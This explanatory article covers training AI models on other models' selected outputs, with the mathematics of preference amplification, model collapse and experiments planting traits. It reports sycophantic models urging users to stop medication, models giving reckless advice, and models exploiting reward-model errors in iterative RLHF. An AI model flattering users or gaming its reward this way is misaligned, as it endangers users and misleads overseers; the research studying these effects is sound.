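# Training AI models on each other's selected outputs: how preferences and biases build up over successive rounds

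## How one model's selected outputs become another model's training data

Generative AI models learn to produce text or images from large collections of examples. Nearly all of these examples once came from people, as web pages, books and photographs, but developers now add a great deal of synthetic data, which other AI models produced. Usually a person or a program has selected this data first. For example, a user may have picked one picture out of four, or an automatic test may have removed wrong answers. When developers repeat the process over several generations of models, the selector's preference can build up in the outputs, spread to models whose makers never wanted it, fade, or reverse. Researchers have studied these loops since about 2023, mostly under the name "self-consuming training", and they disagree about which outcome to expect.

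Suppose two companies each run an image model. Model A's users see several pictures for every request and tend to keep and post the ones with warm colours. Model B's users also post its pictures, but without favouring any colours. Someone combines both sets with ordinary photographs and publishes everything as one dataset, and both companies train their next versions on it. The new version of A makes somewhat warmer pictures. So does the new version of B, although B's users didn't select for warmth. A's users then choose again from pictures that are already warmer than before.

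### The four steps of a round

Each round of this loop has four steps: the models generate outputs, a selector keeps some of them, someone mixes the kept outputs with other data, and the developers train the next versions on the mixture. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop for a single model that trains on its own outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extends it to two models that also train on each other's outputs.

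The models can generate different kinds of output. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, one model may write captions for images while the other makes images from captions, so each model's output is the other's input.

Selection, or curation, varies more. The selector may be the public, a paid annotator, a program that runs tests, or another AI model trained to score outputs. The number of outputs to choose from also matters, since a person who prefers warm pictures may not find one if shown only two.

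How much selection affects a model depends on the mix of its training data. Zhang and colleagues build each model's training data from real data (a fixed body of material that no model in the loop produced), model outputs that nobody selected, and curated outputs. The real-data share is the fraction of real data, and the curated share is the fraction of curated outputs. The cross-model share is the fraction of a model's synthetic data that came from other models. When it is zero, neither model trains on the other's outputs. The companies may retrain at the same time, or one may go first, in which case the other trains on the outputs of an already updated model.

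Each round of training can start from one of two models. In restarted training, developers return to the same original model every round, so only the data carries anything forward. In continued training, they train the previous round's model further, so its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) carry over as well. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted traits such as superstitious optimism in language models and tried both approaches. Under one of their training methods, what happened to the trait depended on which approach they used.

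Drift is any change in a measured trait from one round to a later one. Amplification is drift that strengthens a trait beyond its level at the start of the loop. The models have reached a stable point if another round of training leaves them unchanged.

### K-way choice

Ferbach and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues describe the selector with the same rule, K-way choice. The selector sees K outputs, x₁ to x_K, and keeps one. Each output has a reward r, a number that expresses how much the selector likes it, and the probability of keeping output x_k is

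$$P(\text{keep } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

If a warm picture has reward 1 and a cool one has reward 0, the selector keeps the warm one with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718/3.718, or about 73%, and the cool one with probability 27%. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 11 and 10 would give the same result. A gap of 3 would give 95% and 5%. For two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to describe paired comparisons. The version for any K is called Luce's choice rule.

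As Ferbach and colleagues point out, the next model trains without the rewards or the rejected pictures. It gets only the pictures users kept, and warm ones are more common among these. Suppose half of model A's pictures are warm and its users always compare two. A quarter of the time both pictures are warm, so users keep a warm one. Half the time only one is warm, and users keep it with probability 73.1%. One round of selection therefore raises the share of warm pictures from 50% to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.731, or 61.6%.

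Now suppose the dataset is one half photographs, one quarter kept pictures from A and one quarter unselected pictures from B, and that half of the photographs and half of B's pictures are warm. Then 52.9% of the dataset is warm. If both models learn to reproduce it exactly, both move from 50% to 52.9% warm in one round, so B moves as far as A toward the taste of people who never used B. The real-data share in this example is 50%, the curated share 25% and the cross-model share 50%.

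The formula simplifies how selectors work. A program that tests sixteen candidate answers can keep all sixteen or none, which a K-way choice does not allow. Several of the selectors that developers use apply pass-or-fail tests of this kind.

### Routes from one model to another

A well-documented route for images begins with Midjourney, a commercial image generator that people have used through the chat service Discord. Its bot answers a prompt with four images, and users can ask for an enlarged, or "upscaled", version of the one they prefer. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) downloaded the public chat history and assembled JourneyDB, a dataset of 4,692,751 images with their prompts. According to Ferbach and colleagues, it includes only upscaled images, so it reflects what users liked as well as what Midjourney can draw. JourneyDB has about 1.73 million distinct prompts, or some 2.7 images for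 each, so users must often have kept several images from one set or run the same prompt again, which means the dataset is not a clean record of one choice out of four.

Sun and colleagues built JourneyDB mainly to test how well AI systems understand generated images, but developers have since trained image generators on it. *BLIP3-o* (2025) describes one whose fully open version was trained on 25 million public images, at most about a fifth of them from JourneyDB. Its developers then tuned it on 60,000 more examples, which they made largely with OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Ovis-U1 Technical Report* (2025) describes another, trained on both JourneyDB and pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection scraped from the web. Its developers kept only the LAION pictures with an aesthetic score above 6. A single model can therefore learn from images that reflect the taste of Discord users and from images that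 an automatic scorer rated highly.

Developers train models on other models' selected outputs because it works. *Janus-Pro* (2025), on an image model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that real images had been noisy and had led to unstable, ugly results. The developers added about 72 million synthetic images chosen for their looks, for a 1:1 ratio of real to synthetic data, and the model then learned faster and made better-looking pictures. A survey, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), calls the harvesting of images from closed commercial models a "rapidly dominant paradigm". Some of these pipelines also select images, using a program that checks each one and requests another if it fails.

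With language models, the practice goes back at least to Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 project that Zhang and colleagues give as their example. Its makers reduced the need for human annotation by fine-tuning one language model on instruction data that another had generated. Current pipelines draw on many more models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For programming questions, the team collected up to 16 answers per prompt from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and kept the ones that passed tests that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had written. For chat and safety, they took answers from DeepSeek R1.

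Ettinger and colleagues also built preference datasets, which pair a chosen answer to each prompt with a rejected one. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, they took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B, a large Alibaba model, and the rejected answer from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B. No judge compared the two answers; the developers relied on the larger model to do better. For the chat version, they added pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models, and the worst answer became the rejected one. One company's model therefore supplied much of the preference in a dataset whose text came from several companies' models.

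Training on pairs is not quite curation in the sense above, because the model also learns from the rejected answer. Ettinger and colleagues found that further training on the Qwen3 32B answers alone made Olmo 3 worse, but training on the same answers paired with bad ones improved it.

The Allen Institute tried to remove traces of the source models. Its filters dropped examples that mentioned other AI developers, as well as reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Before training the larger model, the team also removed answers in which a model called itself something other than Olmo. Filters like these catch what their designers thought to look for, so they would probably miss a habit of tone or emphasis.

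*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a similar method at a larger scale. The chipmaker used Qwen3 models to write factual questions from encyclopedia articles, reasoning about moral scenarios, and 5.4 million summaries of court cases, all for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. NVIDIA's next models use another company's output at a different step. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a reward model (an AI judge that scores answers) compares each answer from the model in training with one fixed answer from Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Gemma's answer is the standard that the Nemotron model's answers have to beat, so it affects which of them are selected but is not itself added to the training data.

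Outputs can also travel more than one step. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained on a dataset that NVIDIA had published and that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had largely written. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset takes on conditions from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

These routes mostly run one way, from a stronger or older model to a newer one, and nothing in the developers' reports shows Olmo's outputs flowing back to Qwen. The web can complete the loop, because people post model outputs and later developers scrape them. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found images from four earlier image generators, including DALL-E, in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other popular models. So the evidence for the single links is strong, but the full loop, with the same selector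 used in round after round, appears mostly in researchers' theoretical models and laboratory experiments.

### Model collapse and amplification by selection

Model collapse is a loss of quality or variety when developers train models repeatedly on model outputs. Unlike the buildup of a selector's preferences, it needs no selector. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described it in 2023 and reported in *Nature* the next year, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), that indiscriminate training on model outputs makes the tails of the original distribution, its rare cases, disappear. Alemohammad and colleagues showed the mechanism by drawing a limited sample from a bell curve, fitting a new curve to it, and repeating the process with each new curve. Every fit misses slightly, so over many rounds the mean wanders at random and the spread shrinks to zero, even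 though nobody preferred one output to another. Similarly, when they trained image generators only on synthetic images, handwritten digits were illegible after ten generations.

Amplification by selection does not depend on the errors that cause collapse. In the example of the warm pictures, both models copied their dataset perfectly, yet the share of warm pictures still rose. Larger samples slow collapse but don't weaken a selector's preferences. Selection also shifts the outputs in a consistent direction, whereas the errors behind collapse make the mean drift at random. Selection can also reduce variety without reducing quality. When Alemohammad and colleagues set their generators to favour typical, high-quality images, a rough stand-in for human picking, the images stayed realistic but their variety fell even faster than it had without that setting. An observer who measured only variety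 could therefore mistake one effect for the other.

Researchers disagree about the effect of many rounds of selection. Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model trained only on its own curated outputs drifts towards the highest reward available, which suggests that preferences grow stronger. Roe and colleagues found that planted traits mostly persisted or faded. Others argue that enough real data keeps the drift within bounds, or that models trained on each other's outputs become alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when models exchange curated data, people who select more of a model's outputs by their own preference may end up with a model that suits them less.

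## The case that repeated selection amplifies a preference

The case for amplification is easiest to follow in a loop with one model, no real data and a selector whose preferences never change. Each version trains only on the outputs of the previous version that the selector kept by K-way choice. Ferbach and colleagues proved where this loop leads if training is perfect, meaning that the new model produces each output exactly as often as it occurs among the kept ones.

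### What one round does to an output

Write p_t(x) for the probability that the model produces output x in round t. Selection and training multiply this probability by a factor H:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_{K-1})}}\right]$$

E is the average over the K − 1 rivals that the selector sees alongside x, all from the same model. Without the K in the numerator, the fraction is the probability that the selector keeps x. A selector choosing at random would keep x with probability 1/K, so H measures how many times as likely x is to be kept as it would be under random choice. An output with H = 1.5 is 1.5 times as common in the next version, and an output with H = 0.5 is half as common.

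H rises with the reward but never exceeds K, because an output can at most win every comparison it enters. If users choose between two pictures, a picture's probability can at most double in one round. A style that makes up one picture in a million therefore needs at least 19 rounds to reach half of the outputs, however strongly users prefer it. Ferbach and colleagues describe a small K as a form of regularization, which limits how far one round can move the model.

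As K grows, the rivals' rewards average out and H approaches a simpler expression:

$$H(x) \to \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

In each round, an output becomes more likely if its e^r is above the model's average and less likely if it is below. The average rises as the better-liked outputs become more common, so an output that became more likely in one round may become less likely in a later one.

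### The warm pictures again

Suppose a warm picture has reward 1, a neutral one has reward 0, and 10% of the model's pictures start out warm. (The numbers in this example are an illustration calculated from the formula for H. They don't come from an experiment.) With K = 2, a warm picture that meets a neutral one wins 73.1% of the time, for a factor of 1.462. If it meets another warm picture, the factor is 1. A share p of the rivals are warm, so after one round the warm share has gone from p to

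$$p + 0.462\,p(1-p)$$

The same calculation for larger sets of pictures gives a faster rise.

| Round | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 18% | 23% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% | 69% |
| 5 | 47% | 80% | 94% |
| 10 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

The rise is slow at first, fastest around the middle and slow again at the end, because p(1−p) is small when nearly all the pictures are alike. This curve is familiar in biology. In *Population Genetics and Evolution*, a set of notes from 2018, the share x of a gene variant with advantage s grows at the rate sx(1−x), and any variant with a positive advantage eventually takes over if it is present at the start. Neither that equation nor Ferbach and colleagues' proof includes the random loss of rare variants.

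The size of the reward gap therefore affects how long the takeover takes but not whether it happens. With a gap of 0.1 instead of 1, and K = 2, the warm share would take more than 90 rounds to rise from 10% to 92%. If each round is a new generation of a commercial model, a preference this weak would take decades to dominate, and users' tastes are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

### The link to reinforcement learning from human feedback

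Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to fit a model to people's preferences. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between outputs, then adjust the main model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. A penalty of strength β keeps the main model close to the version it started from.

The optimal model under RLHF with penalty weight β gives each output its original probability times e^{r(x)/β}, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In the selection loop with very large K, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^{r(x)} and rescales, so t rounds multiply it by e^{t·r(x)} and rescale. These results are identical when β = 1/t, so five rounds of selection have the same effect as RLHF with β = 0.2, and fifty rounds the same effect as β = 0.02.

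Ferbach and colleagues call this surprising, since the developers in the loop only copy what users kept and never try to maximize a reward. The loop is also harder to control than RLHF. Developers who use RLHF choose the penalty and can test several values before they release anything, whereas in the loop nobody chooses the penalty and it weakens with every round.

### Where many rounds lead

Ferbach and colleagues' first main result concerns the average of e^r over the model's outputs. Each round raises it by at least a certain amount:

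$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\left[e^{r}\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[e^{r}\right] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here Var is the variance, a measure of how much the outputs differ in e^r, and r_* is the highest reward that the first model's outputs can reach. If every output had the same reward, selection would favor none of them and the model would not change. In the example with K = 2, the average of e^r starts at 1.172. The inequality guarantees a rise of at least 0.049 in the first round, and the actual rise is 0.071.

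The average cannot exceed e^{r_*}, so the guaranteed increases must have a finite sum, which is only possible if the variance shrinks to zero. Fisher's fundamental theorem in population genetics is a closely related result. It relates the rise in a population's mean fitness to its variance in fitness, and there too selection stops once the fittest type has taken over.

The second main result is that if the first model had some chance of producing outputs with the top reward, the loop converges to producing only those outputs, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. For example, if 30% of the first model's top-reward pictures were portraits, 30% of the final model's pictures will be portraits.

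This means that a well-liked trait can grow for several rounds and then die out. Suppose 1% of the pictures are golden, with reward 2, 10% are warm, with reward 1, and the rest are neutral. With very large K, after two rounds the warm share has risen from 10% to 34% and the golden share from 1% to 25%. An observer who stopped there would wrongly expect warm pictures to dominate, but after five rounds golden pictures make up 93% of the outputs and warm ones only 6%.

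However, Ferbach and colleagues show that any model whose outputs all have the same reward is stable, even if that reward is low. For example, a model that produces only neutral pictures will keep producing them, because its users never see a warm one to select.

### Airplanes in the laboratory

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, including airplanes. They started with an image generator already trained on these photographs. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images. They selected 2,500 of these by K-way choice and trained the next version on them. The reward for each image was five times the probability that a separate classifier assigned to "airplane". Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and airplanes came to dominate the output.

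Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, repeated the result with a different type of image generator. They ranked the ten classes, with airplanes first and trucks last, and airplanes again became increasingly common. They then ranked the hundred classes of a related collection, CIFAR-100, by little more than alphabetical order, and the classes near the top of the list became more common. The loop evidently amplifies an arbitrary preference just as well.

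The most detailed figures come from Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They let the selector's preferences drift towards what the model produced, but slowly enough that a selector who began by liking airplanes kept liking them. The share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in twenty rounds. When the selector began by liking cats, cats came to dominate instead. With an older type of generator, whose images grew blurry over the rounds, airplanes reached between 58% and 59% after ten rounds in each of three runs.

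The share of airplanes rose, as the theory predicts, but more slowly. With the rewards and the very large K that Wei and colleagues used, the formula predicts a rise from 10% to 94% in a single round. Some of the shortfall may come from the limited pool of candidates. Wei and colleagues kept 5,000 of 10,000 images per round, and if about 1,000 of the candidates show airplanes, these can fill at most a fifth of the kept set unless the selector keeps some images more than once. Training was also brief, and they point out that a real model never matches its training data exactly.

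When Wei and colleagues weakened the preference by making the reward five times smaller, the classes stayed close to balanced, whereas the formula predicts 94% airplanes after five rounds. They attributed this to nearly equal selection weights. But a clear airplane should still have had about 2.7 times the weight of a clear cat, the same advantage that warm pictures have in the table above. It seems that ordinary training can lose a mild preference that perfect training would amplify.

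The share of airplanes rose at nearly the same rate with ten candidates per choice as with an unlimited number, and more slowly with two. For text, Wei and colleagues used GPT-2, a small, old language model, with a selector that favored sports news. By round ten, more than 90% of the model's output was about sports. But the mix of topics fluctuated from round to round, and it was uneven even when the team trained the model only on a balanced set of real articles. These results are therefore weak evidence for the smooth curve the theory predicts. In Roe and colleagues' experiments with language models, planted traits mostly didn't grow.

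### Biases that no selector asked for

In a second experiment on CIFAR-10, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded images for the classifier's confidence, regardless of class. The class proportions still grew more unequal over successive rounds, probably because some classes are easier for the classifier to recognize, so rewarding confidence also favours those classes. Three independent runs gave very similar curves, which suggests a systematic effect rather than the random drift of model collapse.

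Routine checks of individual image quality could easily miss this, because precision, which measures how realistic the generated images are, rose during the experiment. A broader measure that compares the generated images with the whole real collection got much worse, and Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of that to the lopsided classes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for side effects of this kind. They studied RLHF, but the link described above carries their result over to selection with very large K. For any trait g of the outputs, whether or not the selector cares about it, one round changes its average by

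$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[g] - \mathbb{E}_t[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t\left(g,\,e^{r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_t\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the trait tends to occur in outputs with a high e^r. A trait therefore becomes more common whenever it correlates with what the selector likes. Suppose 20% of the first model's pictures are sunsets, and 40% of the sunsets are warm, compared with 2.5% of the other pictures. Warm pictures then make up 10% of the total, as before, and 80% of them are sunsets. If users select only for warmth, and not for sunsets, sunsets will still end up as 80% of the output.

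Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's false belief. If agreeable answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers, training on that reward makes the model more sycophantic. The effect is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it almost always gives the same kind of answer, for the same reason that p(1−p) is small at both ends of the warm curve. In their computational experiments, this bias in the reward was common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. The experiments tested optimization against a reward but did not run a loop over several generations.

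They also show that a trait's share can change direction as selection pressure increases, which it does with every round of the loop. Suppose that half of the pictures are cool, all with reward 1. Of the warm half, one in twenty is superb, with reward 3, and the rest are dull, with reward 0. With very large K, the warm share falls from 50% to 42% in the first round, because most warm pictures have a lower reward than the cool ones. In the second round it rises to 74%, because the superb pictures have multiplied. The selector's preferences stayed the same throughout, but a developer who measured the drift after one round would have predicted that the warm share would keep falling.

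Real selectors probably have many hidden correlations like these. Ferbach and colleagues mention LAION-Aesthetics, a group of image datasets that includes generated pictures. A reward model trained on people's ratings of an earlier collection selected the images. According to that collection's documentation, the raters were mostly from Western, educated and wealthy backgrounds. A developer who filters by such a score wants attractive pictures, but may also get more of the subjects and styles that those raters found attractive. The second experiment makes amplification more of a practical worry than the airplane experiment does, because a developer who rewards airplanes knows to count them but may not know to check for a hidden correlation.

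### What the proof takes for granted

The proof requires one fixed reward, but developers often retrain their reward models. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this can go wrong when the new training data comes from the model under evaluation. The model exploits the reward model's errors by producing poor outputs that score highly, and the feedback on those outputs reinforces the errors. In that case, a measurement error builds up rather than a human preference. The end state also depends on using a single reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) found that selection by several rewards can preserve variety under certain conditions.

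The proof also covers only a single model. The factor H multiplies probabilities that the model already had, but outputs from a second model enter the training data regardless of what the first tends to produce. So does real data, and Ferbach and colleagues find much milder amplification when they mix some in.

Because selection multiplies probabilities, an output with probability zero stays at zero. In theory, then, selection can only make the first model's best outputs more common, and the loop can never exceed r_*. Real models, however, generalize from their training data and can produce things that were absent from it or extremely rare. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained a small image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, which it reproduced poorly. They then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs, after a verifier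 had filtered out the bad ones. By the end, its digits looked about as sharp as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The same loop without the filter produced badly degraded digits. In practice, selection may thus carry a preference further than the theorem allows.

New outputs can also work against selection. In biology, new variants come from mutation, and most mutations do not help. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) splits the change in the average of any trait into an effect of selection, which is again a covariance, and an effect of mutation. It shows that fitness is certain to rise only if mutation rates are very low. Training errors have a similar effect in a selection loop. If they spread the outputs more in each round than selection can correct, the average reward may stall or fall, and Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee no longer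 holds.

How long the selection pressure lasts also depends on the form of selection. K-way choice always favours the better of two outputs, so the pressure continues as long as some outputs are better than others. A pass-or-fail test does not distinguish among the outputs that pass. With perfect training, every output would pass after the first round, and further rounds would change nothing.

When training is imperfect, a pass-or-fail test takes many rounds to have its full effect. Yi and colleagues analysed this for linear regression, where the model is a line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) fitted to noisy points. The verifier has its own line and accepts any new point close enough to it. Each round, the model generates points scattered around its current line. The verifier rejects more of the points on the side farther from its own line, so the next fitted line is a little closer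 to the verifier's.

Over repeated rounds, the model moves towards the verifier's estimate of the truth until the two coincide. The verifier's strictness changes how fast this happens, but not where the model ends up. Filtering usually helps at first, because it removes noise and a roughly correct verifier pulls the model in the right direction. Unless the verifier is exactly right, though, the gains level off and can reverse as the model moves past the truth towards the verifier's mistaken estimate. Yi and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with generated digits and with a small language model that wrote summaries. The verifier's bias does build up in the model, but only to the level that the verifier already had. The outputs settle in the middle of what the verifier accepts, whereas K-way choice with perfect training would have driven them to the most extreme reward within reach.

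## The case that traits mostly persist or fade

The proof of amplification requires a selector in every round. Without one, the factor H equals 1 for every output, and a perfectly trained model never changes. But training is never perfect, so a trait could still grow or fade as each model copies the last. Roe and colleagues tested this in their experiments with planted traits and call repeated copying "mostly idempotent". An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, as with rounding a number to the nearest integer. This describes the traits that persisted, but many others faded.

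### Planting and measuring a trait

Roe and colleagues studied seven traits. "Lucky" models wrote about fortune and golden threads, and "bliss" models answered in a mystical, effusive tone. Sycophantic models praised whatever the user had decided, including a plan to replace all their books with rocks. Misaligned models gave reckless advice, such as putting an entire bonus into one startup. The other traits were hopelessness, contempt for humanity, and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares.

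To plant a trait, the team fine-tuned an ordinary model on a small set of examples that another model had written in character. This seeded model then responded to neutral prompts, the team trained the next model on those responses, and so on.

After each round, the model answered twelve prompts that could bring out the trait but didn't ask for it. One prompt for the lucky trait was "I found twenty dollars on the sidewalk today." GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave every answer two scores from 1 to 100, one for the strength of the trait and one for coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score in any round from the fourth onward was at least 15 points above the seeded model's. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points so that noise in the judge's scores wouldn't be mistaken for amplification. The rule is generous in that a single high round is enough, but it misses slow growth.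 A trait that gained two points per round would need eight rounds to count.

### Copying without selection

In supervised finetuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In their main supervised runs, Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model each round and did not select among the answers. The results were erratic when the datasets were small. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per round, the lucky score of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, rose. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Two more examples of the trait should, if anything, have strengthened it, so the rise with 24 looks like chance.

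Larger datasets gave steadier results. When each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss score stayed roughly level. With enough seed examples, bliss lasted at least 20 rounds without growing.

The team also trained models on free-form documents, to imitate how AI-written web pages enter the training data of later models. Each document continued a neutral opening such as "Teenager wins national science competition". Only 12 of 270 trials amplified a trait: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, the trait grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

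Roe and colleagues tested whether the supervised cases of growth were due to chance by repeating a sample of them with new random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in sampling and training. For half of the repeats, they reused the original model with the trait already planted, and for the other half they planted the trait again.

| Trait | Grew again, same seeded model | Grew again, trait planted afresh |
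|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about NVIDIA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The figure of 1 in 170 makes growth look rarer than it is, because many of the new attempts to instill a trait probably failed. Hopelessness was barely detectable after 14 seed examples, strong after 16 and dominant after 18. With a threshold this sharp, a new random seed can leave the model without the trait, so there is nothing to amplify. The rate of 43 in 170 better reflects how often a trait that is already present grows again, although it comes only from settings that had produced growth before. Growth also isn't always a fluke, since hopelessness grew again in more than half of the repeats that kept the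 seeded model.

### Preference optimization

The main exception involved direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to RLHF. DPO needs no separate reward model. Training uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers, like those for Olmo 3, and minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(x^{+})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{+})} \;-\; \beta\log\frac{p(x^{-})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{-})}\right)\right]$$

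Here x⁺ is the chosen answer, x⁻ the rejected one, p the model in training, and p_ref a frozen reference model, usually the version from which training starts. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss by making the chosen answer more likely, relative to the reference, and the rejected answer less likely. Pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence. As in RLHF, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference.

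In each round after the first, Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the previous round's model and the rejected answers from the original model. The setup represents a company whose users always prefer its latest version. Under continued training, the lucky and bliss traits grew strongly across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. All these runs used Qwen3-4B.

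The lucky trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the original model. DPO seems to need only some difference between an older and a newer model, which it then extends in the same direction. In the early rounds, this difference was sometimes too small to show up in the judge's scores.

When the team restarted from the original model every round, the scores mostly stayed level. Roe and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could prevent amplification by limiting how many successive rounds of DPO they apply to the same model. Reliable growth required both continued training and a preference for the newest outputs. Under supervised finetuning, hopelessness followed much the same pattern whether training restarted or continued, and continued training on documents produced no clear growth.

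It is less certain that restarts would protect a model that developers trained for longer. If DPO reached the exact minimum of its loss on these pairs, a restarted model in round t would give each output the probability

$$p_t(x) \;\propto\; p_0(x)\left(\frac{p_{t-1}(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where p₀ is the original model. Roe and colleagues used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4, so the exponent was always at least 2.5, and a trait that had become more common should have become more common still. Suppose 10% of the original model's answers have the trait, and 20% of the previous round's answers do. Even with β = 0.4, perfect DPO would raise the share to 46% in one round, despite the restart.

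The real runs made a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and probably stopped far short of that minimum. The evidence from longer training is mixed. With 600 pairs and a constant learning rate, the lucky score rose after restarts but stopped rising after the second round. Much higher learning rates mostly made the models incoherent.

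### Incoherence as a brake

Roe and colleagues argue that amplification tends to be self-defeating, because a model with an extreme trait usually stops making sense. This happened to several of their models. One lucky model ended up answering almost entirely in emojis, and the judge scored it close to the maximum for luckiness. A hopeless version of Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the study, kept repeating "I'm sorry". In cases like these, the trait score may partly measure the breakdown.

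Loss of coherence was a much weaker brake under continued DPO. Every lucky run with at least 80 new pairs per round amplified the trait, but only three, which combined the larger datasets with the smallest values of β, lost coherence sharply. In the other amplified runs, the models had more plausible ways to continue a sentence than before, so they were not just stuck on a few stock phrases. Sentences became much shorter, however, which an attentive developer might notice.

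Sycophancy is a more troubling exception because the amplified models stayed fluent even under supervised finetuning, though they relied on stock phrases of praise. They encouraged users to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. A developer who checks for garbled text would catch the emoji model but could easily release the sycophantic one. Users may also like flattery, so the traits most likely to be selected are not necessarily the ones that make a model's text garbled.

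### Why a copy can preserve a bias

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023), first circulated in 2022, gave a theoretical reason for persistence before these experiments were done. It studied models that label data for their own successors. In its main example, people post photographs online, some with tags written by a model, and developers later collect the tagged photographs to train the next model from scratch. Each round adds m human-labeled examples and k model-labeled examples to all the earlier data. Nobody selects among the model's labels.

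Their result depends on a condition called uniform faithfulness. A training method is uniformly faithful if, for a given kind of input, the bias of the finished model is always within some small amount δ of the bias in its training labels, whatever those labels are. The bias could be the share of healthcare workers that the model tags as nurses, for example. If the method meets this condition, and δ does not grow as the dataset gets larger, the model's bias never differs from the original human bias by more than

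$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The bias stays bounded because new human labels dilute the errors that training adds. In the long run, a fraction k/(m+k) of the labels carry the model's own excess bias b, and training adds at most δ to the bias of the data. In the worst case, b = δ + b·k/(m+k), so b = δ(m+k)/m. The excess bias is therefore at most 2δ if the model writes half of the new labels, and at most 5δ if it writes 80% of them.

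Whether a model preserves the proportions in its training data depends on how it chooses its answers. Suppose two thirds of the healthcare workers in a dataset are nurses, the rest are doctors, and the photographs give no clue which is which. A model that always picks the likeliest label will label every new photograph "nurse". Once it has doubled the size of the dataset, 83% of all the labels in it will be "nurse". A model that samples labels in proportion to their probability will label two thirds of the new photographs "nurse", so the dataset's proportions will stay the same.

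In their first experiment, Taori and Hashimoto trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which showed dogs. The classifier then supplied 80% of the new labels in each of about 90 rounds. The share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, the condition failed and the bias grew. In a collection of everyday scenes, women made up 70% of the people doing activities that the data associated with women. The first model already labelled 90% of these people as women, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. With GPT-2, the method of generating text made a similar difference. The average number of quotation marks in its output, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable continuation.

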